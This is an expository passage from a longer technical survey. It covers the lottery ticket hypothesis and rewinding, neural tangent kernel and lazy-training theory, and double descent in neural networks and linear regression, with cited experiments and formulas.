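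The effect was larger on CIFAR-10, in networks with two, four and six convolutional layers. The best tickets reached their lowest validation loss 2.5 to 3.5 times faster than the full networks and gained 3.3 to 3.5 points of accuracy. Tickets with just over 2% of the weights still did better than the full networks. But moderately pruned versions of the two smaller networks kept their accuracy even when their initial weights were re-drawn, so the mask alone may have been enough at that level of pruning.

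### What failed on larger networks

Frankle and Carbin's original paper already reported limits to the finding. At the usual learning rate of 0.1, they found no tickets in VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network with 20 million weights, or in a small residual network. Lowering the rate to 0.01 restored the tickets' advantage over re-drawn weights but made the full networks less accurate. With learning-rate warmup, they found tickets in VGG-19 at 0.1, some as small as 1.5% of the weights. For the residual network, warmup worked at 0.03, but no setting they tried worked at 0.1.

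Liu, Sun and colleagues tested the effect of the learning rate in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018). They pruned networks once on CIFAR-10 and compared training from the original initial weights with training from new random ones. The table gives their test accuracies with 80% of the weights removed.

| Network | Learning rate | Full network | Ticket, original initial weights | Same mask, new random weights |
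| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 0.01 | 92.69% | 92.75% | 92.07% |
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 93.76% | 93.74% | 93.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 91.06% | 90.92% | 89.71% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 93.48% | 91.83% | 91.69% |

The original weights help only at the lower learning rate, 0.01. At 0.1, the differences between original and new random weights are within the variation between runs, and new random weights trained at 0.1 beat the tickets trained at 0.01. So the advantage of a ticket appeared only in a badly tuned setting, much as the penalty for large batches did in the previous section.

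Frankle and Carbin replied that pruning 80% of the weights is too little to show the effect of the initial weights. They confirmed that VGG-19 networks pruned by up to 80% train well from new random weights, but found that the initial weights matter beyond that. Their tickets, trained with warmup, worked with as few as 1.5% of the weights. Later measurements support their claim about 80%. VGG-16 is so oversized that randomly chosen subnetworks match the full network as long as more than about 17% of the weights remain.

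On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues removed 60% of the convolutional weights from a trained ResNet-50. After a little further training, the pruned network reached 76.09% accuracy, compared with 76.15% for the full network. The same sparse network trained from new random weights reached only 73.69%, or 74.91% with a longer schedule.

Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, then tested the tickets themselves at this scale, in ResNet-50 on ImageNet and in a transformer that translates English into German. They took masks from networks pruned gradually during training, at sparsities from 50% to 98%, and retrained from the original initial weights. Neither these retrained networks nor ones with new random weights ever matched the networks pruned during training, and the gap grew with sparsity. The masks came from one gradual pruning run instead of the repeated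 rounds Frankle and Carbin used, but Gale and colleagues thought the harder tasks and larger models were a more likely cause of the gap.

Removing small weights during training also produced the best sparse ResNet-50 of the time. With 80% of its weights removed, the network reached 76.52% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.69% for the full network, although it trained for 1.5 times as many steps. So pruning during or after training can find good sparse networks at ImageNet scale, but training such networks from the start, which worked in small models, did not carry over.

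### Rewinding, and why it helps

The fix was a small change to step 4, called rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to their values at some early training step k instead of their initial values. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), resetting to training step 0 gave no tickets in VGG-19 or the small residual network at their standard settings, but rewinding to step 100 for VGG-19 and step 500 for the residual network gave subnetworks more accurate than the original networks.

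Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, offered an explanation based on SGD noise, the randomness that comes from the order of the training examples and from random changes to images. Train a network for k steps, make two copies, and train both to the end with different noise. This gives two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂. Then measure the error E of every network on the straight line between them:

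barrier = max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)], for α between 0 and 1

If the barrier is close to zero, the two solutions are linearly mode connected. Frankle and colleagues called the network stable at step k if the barrier was under 2 percentage points.

At initialization, only the small MNIST network was stable. For the others, error along the line between the two copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing, even though each copy performed well on its own. But every network became stable early in training, and the subnetworks found by iterative magnitude pruning became stable at least as early.

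| Network and data | Full network stable from | Pruned subnetwork stable from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (3% of training) | step 500 (0.8%) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

At the extreme sparsities tested, subnetworks reached full accuracy only when they were stable. A ResNet-50 subnetwork reset to initialization reached 73.7%, barely above the 73.1% of a randomly pruned one and 2.4 points below the full network. When rewound to about epoch 5, when it became stable, it matched the full network. This also fits the earlier failures, because the lower learning rates and warmup that Frankle and Carbin had needed made their subnetworks stable from the start.

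Stability alone is not enough for full accuracy. Some of the CIFAR-10 subnetworks remained stable but lost accuracy when Frankle and colleagues rewound them to a very late step, and no rewinding point restored ResNet-20 to full accuracy when it kept less than 13.4% of its weights. The experiment also can't establish that stability causes the accuracy, since rewinding to a later step changes both.

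Later work suggests why the two go together. According to the summary in *Find a Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025), iterative pruning works only if the subnetwork, after pruning and resetting, still lies in the same basin as the solution that produced the mask, meaning that training leads it back to the same region of low loss. On this account, the mask carries information about an already trained solution, whereas the original idea was that the subnetwork got a lucky draw at initialization. This makes the hoped-for savings in compute look unlikely, because getting that information requires training the full network first.

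Rewinding still requires at least one complete training run to find out which weights to keep. After that, the sparse part of a ResNet-50 run could start at epoch 5.

### Pruning before training

The low-compute method that Frankle and Carbin had hoped for requires choosing the mask without training first. Several groups proposed ways to do this. SNIP scores each initial weight by how sensitive the loss is to removing it, GraSP tries to preserve the flow of gradients through the network, and SynFlow uses no training data.

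Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, compared these three methods, and removing the smallest initial weights, with pruning after training. All four were more accurate than random pruning but less accurate than pruning after training. The team then shuffled each mask at random within each layer, which kept the number of weights per layer but changed which ones remained. Accuracy stayed the same or improved, as it did when they drew new initial weights. So the methods' choice of how many weights to keep in each layer mattered, but their choice of individual weights added nothing. Either change lowers accuracy when the mask is found after training.

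### The signs of the weights

A mask found after training may carry information about a solution, but a fresh network may also need other information, such as the initial sign of each weight. Zhou and colleagues (2019) found that when weights are reset to their initial values, restoring the signs matters more than restoring the sizes. Frankle and colleagues (2020) then found that networks with only the signs restored did worse than networks with both signs and sizes restored.

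Oh and colleagues trace that second result to the learned factor and offset in normalization layers. The factor starts at 1 and almost always stays positive, so only its size is informative. They started from learning rate rewinding, a variant of iterative pruning that keeps the trained weights after each round and restarts only the learning rate schedule. In tests on CIFAR-100 with about 9% of the parameters left, they randomized the sizes of the surviving weights but kept their signs and the trained normalization parameters. The network still trained to a solution linearly connected to the original one.

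They then removed the need for trained normalization parameters. During pruning, every forward pass uses a random mixture of the current normalization parameters and their initial values, so the subnetwork learns to work with either. They report that, with the resulting mask and signs, any random initialization can train to about the accuracy of the full network. This is closer to the original hypothesis than rewinding is, because the weights start from random sizes. It still takes no less computation, because finding the mask and signs requires repeated rounds of training, starting with a dense network.

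### Proofs for very wide networks

The theoretical literature is mostly about a different claim, that large random networks contain subnetworks that are already accurate without any training. Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) found such subnetworks, and Malach and colleagues (2020) proved that they exist in sufficiently oversized networks. These "strong" tickets reveal little about how a subnetwork trains. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Universal Compression Theory for Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that the original hypothesis remained unproven for that reason.

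Wang and colleagues prove a related statement for networks whose width grows without limit. You can swap two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, without changing what the network computes. In a very wide layer, many neurons are nearly alike, and you can replace a cluster of them with a few whose contributions are rescaled so that the averages of products of up to k of their weights stay the same. The paper shows that the number of neurons can shrink from d to a power of log d while preserving the learning dynamics.

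The power equals m, the number of weights attached to each neuron. For the basic error bound to vanish, k must be at least 2m, and each cluster needs more than (m + k choose k) neurons. With only 10 weights per neuron, each cluster needs about 30 million neurons, and a neuron in a large transformer has thousands of weights. Compression may do much better in practice, but the theorem guarantees nothing for networks of the size people train. It also compresses whole neurons and adjusts their weights, while a lottery ticket keeps individual weights at their initial values.

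### Language models

The work on language models mostly starts from weights that have already had some training. *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages* (2019) uses rewinding by default, and reports tickets in translation transformers that nearly match the full model. The other main case is BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that developers fine-tune for particular tasks. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies of it. Prasanna and colleagues (2020) found subnetworks of fine-tuned BERT that performed as well as the whole. Subnetworks of similar size from elsewhere in the model did worse, but even the worst of them trained quite well, which suggests that most pretrained weights are useful. Chen and colleagues (2020) found subnetworks in pretrained BERT that trained well and transferred between tasks.

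These tickets are not evidence for the original hypothesis, because they start from weights that have already been pretrained, which is in effect rewinding to a very late step. They do support the narrower claim that a trained model contains sparse versions of itself that work about as well. Similarly, according to a survey entry on models that handle both images and text, subnetworks at 50% to 70% sparsity kept 99% of the full accuracy.

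The models in these experiments all have fewer than a billion parameters, so the results don't show whether rewinding works in models with a billion or more, or how far a developer could prune one after training. A full test of iterative pruning at that size would need many pretraining runs, and the pruned network might not run faster, because scattered zeros speed up a network only with special hardware or software.

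In a 2023 interview, Frankle said he didn't think people should be working on lottery tickets as a research area, because there were more interesting problems. He added that the paper still had lessons for how to do science. Jeffares and van der Schaar quote the interview while arguing that tickets are an edge case.

The stability test is also used outside pruning. Developers can merge several fine-tuned models into one by averaging their weights, and the average of two models is the midpoint of the line between them. If the barrier along that line is low, the merged model will work about as well as the two original models. *Model Merging* (2026) includes the definition from the ticket experiments in the foundations of the subject.

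## The lazy regime: infinitely wide networks as fixed kernels (from 2018)

The theorem on compressing lottery tickets holds only in the limit of infinite width. Seven years earlier, *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) had used the same kind of limit to describe the whole course of training. Gradient descent on an ordinary network follows a complicated path whose endpoint nobody can write down in advance. The paper proved that at infinite width this path follows a simple equation and the trained network makes the same predictions as a kernel method, an older and much better understood kind of model.

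A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel method predicts the label of a new input by combining the labels of the training examples, with weights that depend on how similar those examples are to the new input and to each other. The kernel stays fixed, so the measure of similarity does not adapt to the data.

### Linearization and the neural tangent kernel

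Let f(x; θ) be a network's output on input x, and let θ₀ be its initial weights. If the weights stay close to θ₀, the first-order Taylor expansion is a good approximation:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters, so it has one entry per parameter. This approximation, called the linearization of the network, is linear in the parameters but not in the input, because ∇f(x; θ₀) can depend nonlinearly on x. Training it amounts to linear regression with the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀) as fixed features.

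Now take one gradient step on a single training example (x′, y′) with the squared loss ½(f(x′) − y′)². The step moves the parameters by −η (f(x′) − y′) ∇f(x′). To first order, the output on any other input x changes by

−η (f(x′) − y′) ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The last product is the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on x′ moves the prediction on x. In an ordinary network it changes during training, because the gradients that define it depend on the parameters θ. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the NTK at a random initialization approaches a fixed function and stays there throughout training. That function depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of its initial weights.

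Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that when a network with hidden layers of width n is trained with squared loss, its output stays within a distance of order 1/√n of its linearization's output throughout training. The result requires a learning rate below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel on the training examples.

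### Why the weights barely move

A network with one hidden layer of n neurons shows how the output can change a lot while each weight hardly changes. Write it as

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x)

where σ is the nonlinear function and all the weights aᵢ and wᵢ start as independent random numbers of order one. A sum of n such random terms with average zero has a typical size of √n, so the factor 1/√n keeps the initial output of order one.

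The derivative of f with respect to aᵢ is σ(wᵢ · x)/√n, and with respect to wᵢ it is aᵢ σ′(wᵢ · x) x/√n. Both are of order 1/√n. Three things follow:

- Training moves each weight by an amount of order 1/√n.
- Each neuron's contribution to the output changes by its gradient times its movement, which is of order 1/n. These changes all push the output towards the label, so the n of them add up to a change of order one.
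- Each neuron's gradient changes by only a fraction of order 1/√n. The NTK is an average over n neurons, so it hardly changes either.

With 10,000 neurons, a typical weight moves by about a hundredth of its initial size while the output changes by one unit. Lee and colleagues checked this scaling on 128 MNIST digits, using networks with three hidden layers of width n. The relative change in the first and last weight matrices fell as 1/√n, and in the matrices between hidden layers it fell as 1/n.

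### What the limit offered

With a fixed kernel and squared loss, you can solve for the whole of training. Let K be the matrix of similarities between all pairs of training examples, y the labels and f_t the network's outputs on the training examples at time t. In the limit of small steps,

f_t = y + e^(−ηKt) (f₀ − y)

The error along each eigenvector of K shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where λ is the eigenvalue. If every eigenvalue is positive, the training loss goes to zero, even though it is not a convex function of the weights. The network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. On 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues estimated the two largest eigenvalues at 0.0457 and 0.00108, so the error along the first eigenvector would shrink about 42 times as fast as along the second. Stopping training early therefore keeps the patterns with large eigenvalues and leaves out the rest, which are often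 noise.

The final predictions follow as well. Averaged over random initial weights, the trained network's output on a new input x is

K(x, X) K⁻¹ y

where K(x, X) lists the similarities between x and the training examples. Nobody has to train a network to compute this. Theorists also derived the expected test error of linearized networks for a given target function. As Simon and colleagues point out, these models reproduce double descent and scaling laws too.

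There were good reasons to think this described real networks. Practical networks are wide, and they usually get better as they get wider. Standard weight initialization uses the same 1/√n scale as the theorem. Lee and colleagues also trained a wide residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, using SGD with momentum, and found that its outputs and accuracy closely followed those of its linearization. They suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks may train in this regime.

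Their paper also contained reasons for caution. They used small learning rates, and the gap between a network and its linearization grew with the size of the dataset.

### One multiplier makes a network lazy

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that the weights barely moved because of the scale of the model's output, not its width. They called this behaviour lazy training and showed that multiplying the output by a large number α can produce it in almost any model. The weights then need to move only about 1/α as far to fit the labels, and over such a short distance the gradients hardly change.

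They estimated how far a model is from lazy training with the quantity

κ = (initial error) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)²

where the derivatives are those of the output with respect to the weights. If κ is much smaller than one, the loss can fall a long way before the gradients change. Multiplying the output by α multiplies the second derivative by α and the squared first derivative by α², so κ falls as 1/α, provided the initial error doesn't grow. To prevent that, experimenters subtract the initial output. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), which applies the idea to grokking, the subject of a later section, trains the function

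α [f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀)]

with a learning rate of η₀/α². The learning rate needs this correction because α enters twice, once in the gradient and once in the effect of a weight change on the output. With the correction, the output starts to change at the same speed for every α.

Simon and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a two-layer network of 200 neurons, trained to imitate a teacher network with three. With α = 0.1, the weights grew a lot and their directions clustered around those of the teacher's three neurons. This is feature learning, because the weights came to reflect the structure that produced the labels. With α = 30, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved and never aligned with the teacher's directions.

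Chizat and colleagues had induced the same change by making the initial weights larger, which in a two-layer ReLU network has the same effect as increasing α. With 100-dimensional inputs, test performance worsened as they increased the initial weights, until it levelled off at the linearized model's performance. Convolutional image classifiers also did worse when made lazy, performing no better than some classical linear methods. Chizat and colleagues concluded that lazy training was unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks.

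### Kernels against trained networks

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared networks and kernels on CIFAR-10 in much more detail. It tested fully connected networks and two types of convolutional network, one that flattens the image into a long vector before its last layer and one that averages over all positions in the image. In the basic setup, with small learning rates and no weight decay, the kernels beat the fully connected networks and the flattening convolutional networks but lost to the averaging ones.

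The kernels did better than fully connected networks partly because they have no random initial weights. Averaging the predictions of several fully connected networks closed the gap, which suggests that single networks did worse mainly because of randomness between runs. With the same averaging, the best convolutional networks did much better than the best kernels.

Ordinary training practices also broke the match with the kernel and usually improved accuracy, so the networks that matched the theory best were not the ones an engineer would choose to train. Weight decay added 1 to 2 points of accuracy. A large learning rate added about 1 to 2 points for the fully connected and averaging networks, and 5 points for one version of the flattening network. Weight decay and early stopping together added 10 to 15 points for the flattening network, which then beat its kernels.

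The same study also tested the kernel for an infinitely wide network in which only the last layer trains. This kernel usually did better than the NTK, which describes training all the layers, so training the earlier layers seemed to add little or nothing at infinite width on these image tasks. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the NTK captures what training does.

Accuracy at one dataset size can still be misleading, because the ranking of two models can change with more data. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared rates of improvement instead. They fitted the test error to a power law in the number m of training examples:

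test error ≈ A · m^(−β)

Their main task was to tell dogs from horses in small synthetic images. They trained a small convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer, the kernel of its infinitely wide version, and the kernel of the finite network at its initial weights. Error fell as a power of the dataset size, with exponents of 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the finite-width kernel. Halving the error would therefore take about 10 times as much data for the network, 26 times as much for the infinite-width kernel and 42 times as much for the finite-width kernel. Because the exponents differ, the relative gap in error between the network and the kernels grows with the dataset, however small it is at first.

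The network's exponent stayed higher when they changed the training setup.

| Change to the setup | Network | Infinite-width kernel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.307 | 0.213 |
| Width 16 | 0.276 | 0.213 |
| Width 1,024 | 0.279 | 0.213 |
| Learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 | 0.213 |
| Learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 | 0.213 |
| Full-batch gradient descent | 0.294 | 0.213 |
| No momentum | 0.310 | 0.213 |
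| No early stopping | 0.292 | 0.219 |

Vyas and colleagues had set up the networks so that they must match the kernel at infinite width, so extra width had to increase the error at some point. With 4,000 training images, the network improved as it got wider, then got worse and moved towards the kernel's error. On a second task, with house numbers and 1,000 training images, the decline was stronger by width 4,096.

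They also measured what the networks had learned by computing the NTK from the trained weights instead of the initial ones. After training networks on between 1,000 and 1,024,000 images, they used each network's kernel to fit just 500 images. The kernels from networks that had seen more data did better, so training had put information about the data into the kernel, which cannot happen if the kernel stays fixed.

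These experiments use small images and only two classes, and Vyas and colleagues don't claim that the result holds for every dataset. Running the exact comparison on a large language model is infeasible. The most compute-intensive CIFAR-10 kernels took Lee and Schoenholz's team about 1,200 GPU hours, and the kernel matrix has an entry for every pair of training examples. If each of the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA counted as an example, the matrix would have about 2 × 10²⁴ entries.

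### How wide is wide enough

In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) tested whether the kernel picture holds approximately and leads to better algorithms for optimization, estimating uncertainty and learning a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones. In all three areas, assumptions based on the NTK failed to give reliable predictions or better algorithms.

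Their optimization test shows how hard the assumptions are to meet. Near the kernel regime, the loss is almost a quadratic function of the weights, so a method that uses curvature should converge much faster than gradient descent. A theorem guarantees this for one such method, natural gradient descent, if the NTK's smallest eigenvalue is positive and the gradients on the training examples change little within a certain distance of the initial weights. The networks met the first condition at modest widths, around 500 neurons on synthetic data, but none met the second at any width tested.

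That included a two-layer network with up to 10 million neurons, trained on only 16 examples, for which the theory gives a guarantee at large enough width. The gradient change is inversely proportional to the sixth root of the width, so halving it takes 64 times as many neurons. In a 10-layer wide residual network trained on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the measured change was many orders of magnitude too large, and using more images made it even larger.

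Deeper networks must be wider to stay close to their kernels. The convergence rate is often given as 1/√n, where n is the width, but this usually omits a factor that depends on depth. In one bound, the necessary width grows as the sixth power of the depth, so going from 2 layers to 10 multiplies it by about 16,000. In *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020) found experimentally that if the initial weights are large enough for gradients to grow as they pass back through the layers, the NTK varies a lot between random initializations and changes a lot during training. The variation grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. Earlier tests had mostly used shallow networks, where the problem is small at any scale of initial weights.

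Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, calculated how wide a two-layer network must be for a proof of convergence to apply. He wrote the proof in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step checks. The theorem guarantees that the training error falls exponentially, with a probability that the user chooses. For a probability of 99% and the tanh nonlinearity, it requires 2.5 × 10¹⁵ to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ neurons for 16 training examples, and 1.0 × 10¹⁶ to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ for 32. The inputs in the smaller case have 8 dimensions, so each neuron has 9 trainable weights. Even the narrowest of these networks would have about 55,000 times as many parameters as the largest Llama 3 model.

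These widths are sufficient, but networks may well behave this way at far smaller ones. Most of the required width comes from bounding how far the kernel can drift during training. Bounding the kernel's randomness at initialization requires only about 200 million neurons for 16 examples. Lee and Xiao's team found that networks closely matched their linearizations at widths of one or two thousand, so the proof is probably very loose, but it still can't be cited as a guarantee about any network that someone has actually trained.

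### A defence of the kernel picture

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, argue that critics have dismissed the theory too quickly and that the division between lazy training and feature learning is too simple. They start from Jacot and colleagues' 2018 observation that each hidden neuron's activation changes by a vanishing amount but the combined change doesn't vanish. In their experiments with very wide ReLU networks, the last hidden layer as a whole moved significantly from its initial state. They also prove that its activations don't stay constant in the infinite-width limit.

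In the two-layer calculation above, each of the n activations changes by about 1/√n, so the combined change has a length of order one. The vector of all n activations has a length of about √n, so the relative change goes to zero as n grows. Whether this counts as feature learning depends on whether you measure the absolute or the relative change. The kernel stays fixed either way, so the argument doesn't explain the gap that Vyas and colleagues measured between the exponents.

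If an infinitely wide network also becomes infinitely deep, its kernel no longer distinguishes between new inputs, and the network makes essentially the same prediction for all of them. St-Arnaud and colleagues also show that fully connected ReLU networks avoid this if depth and stopping time grow with the dataset in the right way. This removes one objection to the theory, but only for networks that are much wider than they are deep.

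### Fine-tuning

The linear picture does seem to hold approximately in one important case, the fine-tuning of language models. Simon and colleagues cite Malladi and colleagues (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025) as evidence that fine-tuning happens in a nearly linearized regime. The starting point θ₀ is then the pretrained weights, and the kernel comes from the model's gradients at those weights.

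Chizat's κ may explain why fine-tuning is nearly linear. It is proportional to the initial error, and a pretrained model often starts with a fairly small error on a new task. The model then needs to change less to fit the task, so its gradients have less opportunity to change. If so, the near-linearity is not due to width.

The NTK of a randomly initialized, infinitely wide network depends only on its architecture, so a theorist can compute it without any data. The kernel of a pretrained model also depends on what the model learned in pretraining, and lazy-regime theory doesn't explain how it learned this. Linearizing a pretrained model could still help predict how fine-tuning will change it.

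### What the limit removed

The theorems of 2018 and 2019 are correct, and networks approach their kernels as width grows on a fixed dataset. But it was a mistake to infer that practical networks are close to this limit because they are wide. As Vyas and colleagues note, the equivalence applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, while nearly all practical networks have far more examples than units in a layer. The largest GPT-2, for example, has a width of 1,600.

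The limit also removes feature learning, which most needed explaining. Feature learning consists of changes in the kernel during training, and these go to zero as the width n grows, at a rate close to 1/n in Lee and Xiao's measurements. *Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2019) raised the same objection to infinitely wide Bayesian networks, which average over many possible settings of the weights instead of training one. Their hyperparameters fix the kernel, so they can't learn representations.

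Whether an infinitely wide network behaves as a fixed kernel depends on how its output is scaled. If the output of the two-layer network is divided by n instead of √n, the weights have to move much further to fit the data, and the network still learns features in the infinite-width limit, as the section on width limits and hyperparameter transfer explains.

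## Double descent: test error that falls, rises and falls again (from 2018)

Large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data, even though statistics textbooks warn against models with too many parameters. The textbooks reason that a model that is too simple misses real patterns in the data, which causes error called bias. A model that is too flexible also fits accidents of its training sample, so its predictions would change a lot with a different sample, and the resulting error is called variance. As a model grows, bias falls and variance rises, so test error should trace a U, with the lowest error at an intermediate size.

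Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed that the U-shaped curve of test error against model size is only the first part of a longer curve. The second part begins at the interpolation threshold, where a model has just enough capacity to fit its training data exactly. Test error peaks near this threshold and then falls as the model grows, often below the lowest point of the U. They called this pattern double descent.

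### Random features, small networks and forests

Their simplest model was a two-layer network with a fixed, random first layer, so training it was linear regression on N random features of the input. When more than one set of coefficients fit the data exactly, they chose the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients). On 10,000 MNIST digits, test error followed the U-shaped curve and then peaked at N = 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, test error fell below its earlier minimum.

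They saw a similar curve when they trained both layers on 4,000 images of digits. With ten classes, the network has to match ten numbers per image, so the threshold was at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. Random forests, which average many decision trees, gave a curve of the same shape.

Belkin and colleagues explained the second descent by the norm, or overall size, of the model's coefficients. Just past the threshold, there are few ways to fit the data exactly, and all of them need large coefficients. A larger model can fit the data exactly in more ways, including smoother ones with smaller coefficients. For example, they fitted ten data points with 40 random features and then with 4,000. Both curves passed through every point, but the second was visibly smoother, and the (rescaled) norm of its coefficients was about 159, compared with 695 for the first.

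*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces the peak to at least 1989, in work by Opper and colleagues, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites a paper by Vallet and colleagues from the same year. Belkin and colleagues suggested that few people had noticed the peak because it covers a narrow range of model sizes, and because regularization (any method that discourages complicated solutions) and early stopping (ending training when validation error stops improving) can hide it.

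### Wider networks, longer training and wrong labels

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the pattern in more modern networks. Their main example was ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10. They replaced 15% of the training labels with random wrong ones, varied the width up to the standard 64 channels in the first layer, and trained every network with Adam for 4,000 epochs. Test error fell with width, rose to a peak near the smallest width at which the network could fit the training set, and fell again.

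Double descent also appeared over training time. In a large enough network, test error fell during the early epochs, rose as training error approached zero, and then fell again. In medium-sized networks, which barely fitted the data by the end of training, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early worked best. In small networks, which never fitted the data, test error kept falling.

To cover both cases, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit, on average, with almost no training error. They hypothesized that test error peaks when this number is close to the size of the training set. Widening a network or training it for longer raises its effective complexity. The hypothesis is informal, because they set "almost no training error" at 10% by rule of thumb and had no formula for how wide the peak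 would be.

More training data moves the peak in test error towards larger models, so a model that was past the peak may end up on it. "Deep Double Descent" tested this prediction by training transformers to translate German into English on 4,000 and on 18,000 samples. At some model sizes, the larger dataset gave the worse test loss.

Whether the pattern carries over depends a lot on the conditions that produced it. On CIFAR-10, test error peaked when some labels were wrong but only plateaued when the labels were correct. Peaks did appear without added label noise on CIFAR-100 and in translation. Most of the effects disappeared when Nakkiran and colleagues stopped training at the best moment, though for ResNets on CIFAR-100, test error still peaked as model size increased. They argue that wrong labels only stand in for data that is hard for the model to fit. Still, *Rethinking Bias-Variance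 Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that in most of its experiments test error fell steadily as the network grew, and that the double-descent curve appeared when the experimenters added label noise.

### The peak in linear regression

The same peak appears in linear regression, where you can calculate it exactly. Suppose each label is y = x · β + noise, where x has d independent standard normal features and the noise has variance σ². We fit the coefficients to n examples by least squares. If d is larger than n, many solutions fit the examples exactly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest norm.

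Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the expected test error for any finite n and d. The noise in the training labels adds a variance term of

σ² d/(n − d − 1) when d ≤ n − 2
σ² n/(d − n − 1) when d ≥ n + 2

and the term is infinite when d is within one of n. Above the threshold there is also a bias term, ‖β‖²(1 − n/d). The n examples reveal β along only n directions in a d-dimensional space, and the smallest-norm solution sets the rest to zero. (Strictly, part of this term is variance too, because the directions depend on the sample.) For n = 100 the formulas give the following.

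| Features d | Variance term | Bias term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1.02 σ² | 0 |
| 95 | 23.75 σ² | 0 |
| 105 | 25 σ² | 0.05 ‖β‖² |
| 200 | 1.01 σ² | 0.50 ‖β‖² |
| 1,000 | 0.11 σ² | 0.90 ‖β‖² |

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explains why the variance blows up. When there are almost as many examples as features, only a small part of a new example lies outside the directions that the earlier examples cover. The model still has to fit the new noisy label exactly, and it can adjust only along that small part, so it needs a huge coefficient there. With far more features than examples, a large part of each example lies outside the directions that the others cover, so a small adjustment is enough to fit its noise.

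The table also shows that larger models can do worse even as variance falls, because the bias term grows. A second descent requires the extra features to carry useful information. Belkin, Hsu and Xu modeled this case with 100 features that affect the label, of which the model uses p chosen at random. The unused features act as extra noise. With 40 examples, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, their formula gives a test error of 1.72 for p = 20, about 25 for p = 38 or 42, 1.57 for p = 60 and 0.67 for p = 100, which is the lowest for any p. However, if someone knows which features matter most and adds them in that order, the best model has fewer features than examples, as the textbooks say.

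The same algebra shows how more data can increase test error. Nakkiran's example has 1,000 features, ‖β‖ = 1 and σ = 0.1. Leaving out the unavoidable noise in the test labels, the expected test error is about 0.19 with 900 training examples, 1.0 with 990 and 0.01 with 2,000.

### Tuned regularization removes the peak

All of these calculations fit the training data as closely as possible. Ridge regression instead minimizes the squared error plus a penalty λ‖β‖² on the size of the coefficients. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that in the linear setting above, the best penalty is

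λ = dσ²/‖β‖²

whatever the number of examples. With this penalty, the expected test error never rises as examples are added. They proved a similar result for model size, using models that see a random projection of the input.

Their formula for the error also shows what happens to the peak. With the best penalty, the expected error beyond the unavoidable noise is the average of

Σᵢ σ²/(sᵢ² + λ)

where the sum runs over the d feature directions and sᵢ measures how strongly the training data covers direction i. Without a penalty, a direction that the data barely covers contributes σ²/sᵢ², which can be enormous. With the penalty, it contributes at most σ²/λ = ‖β‖²/d. All d directions together then add at most ‖β‖², which is the error of a model that always predicts zero.

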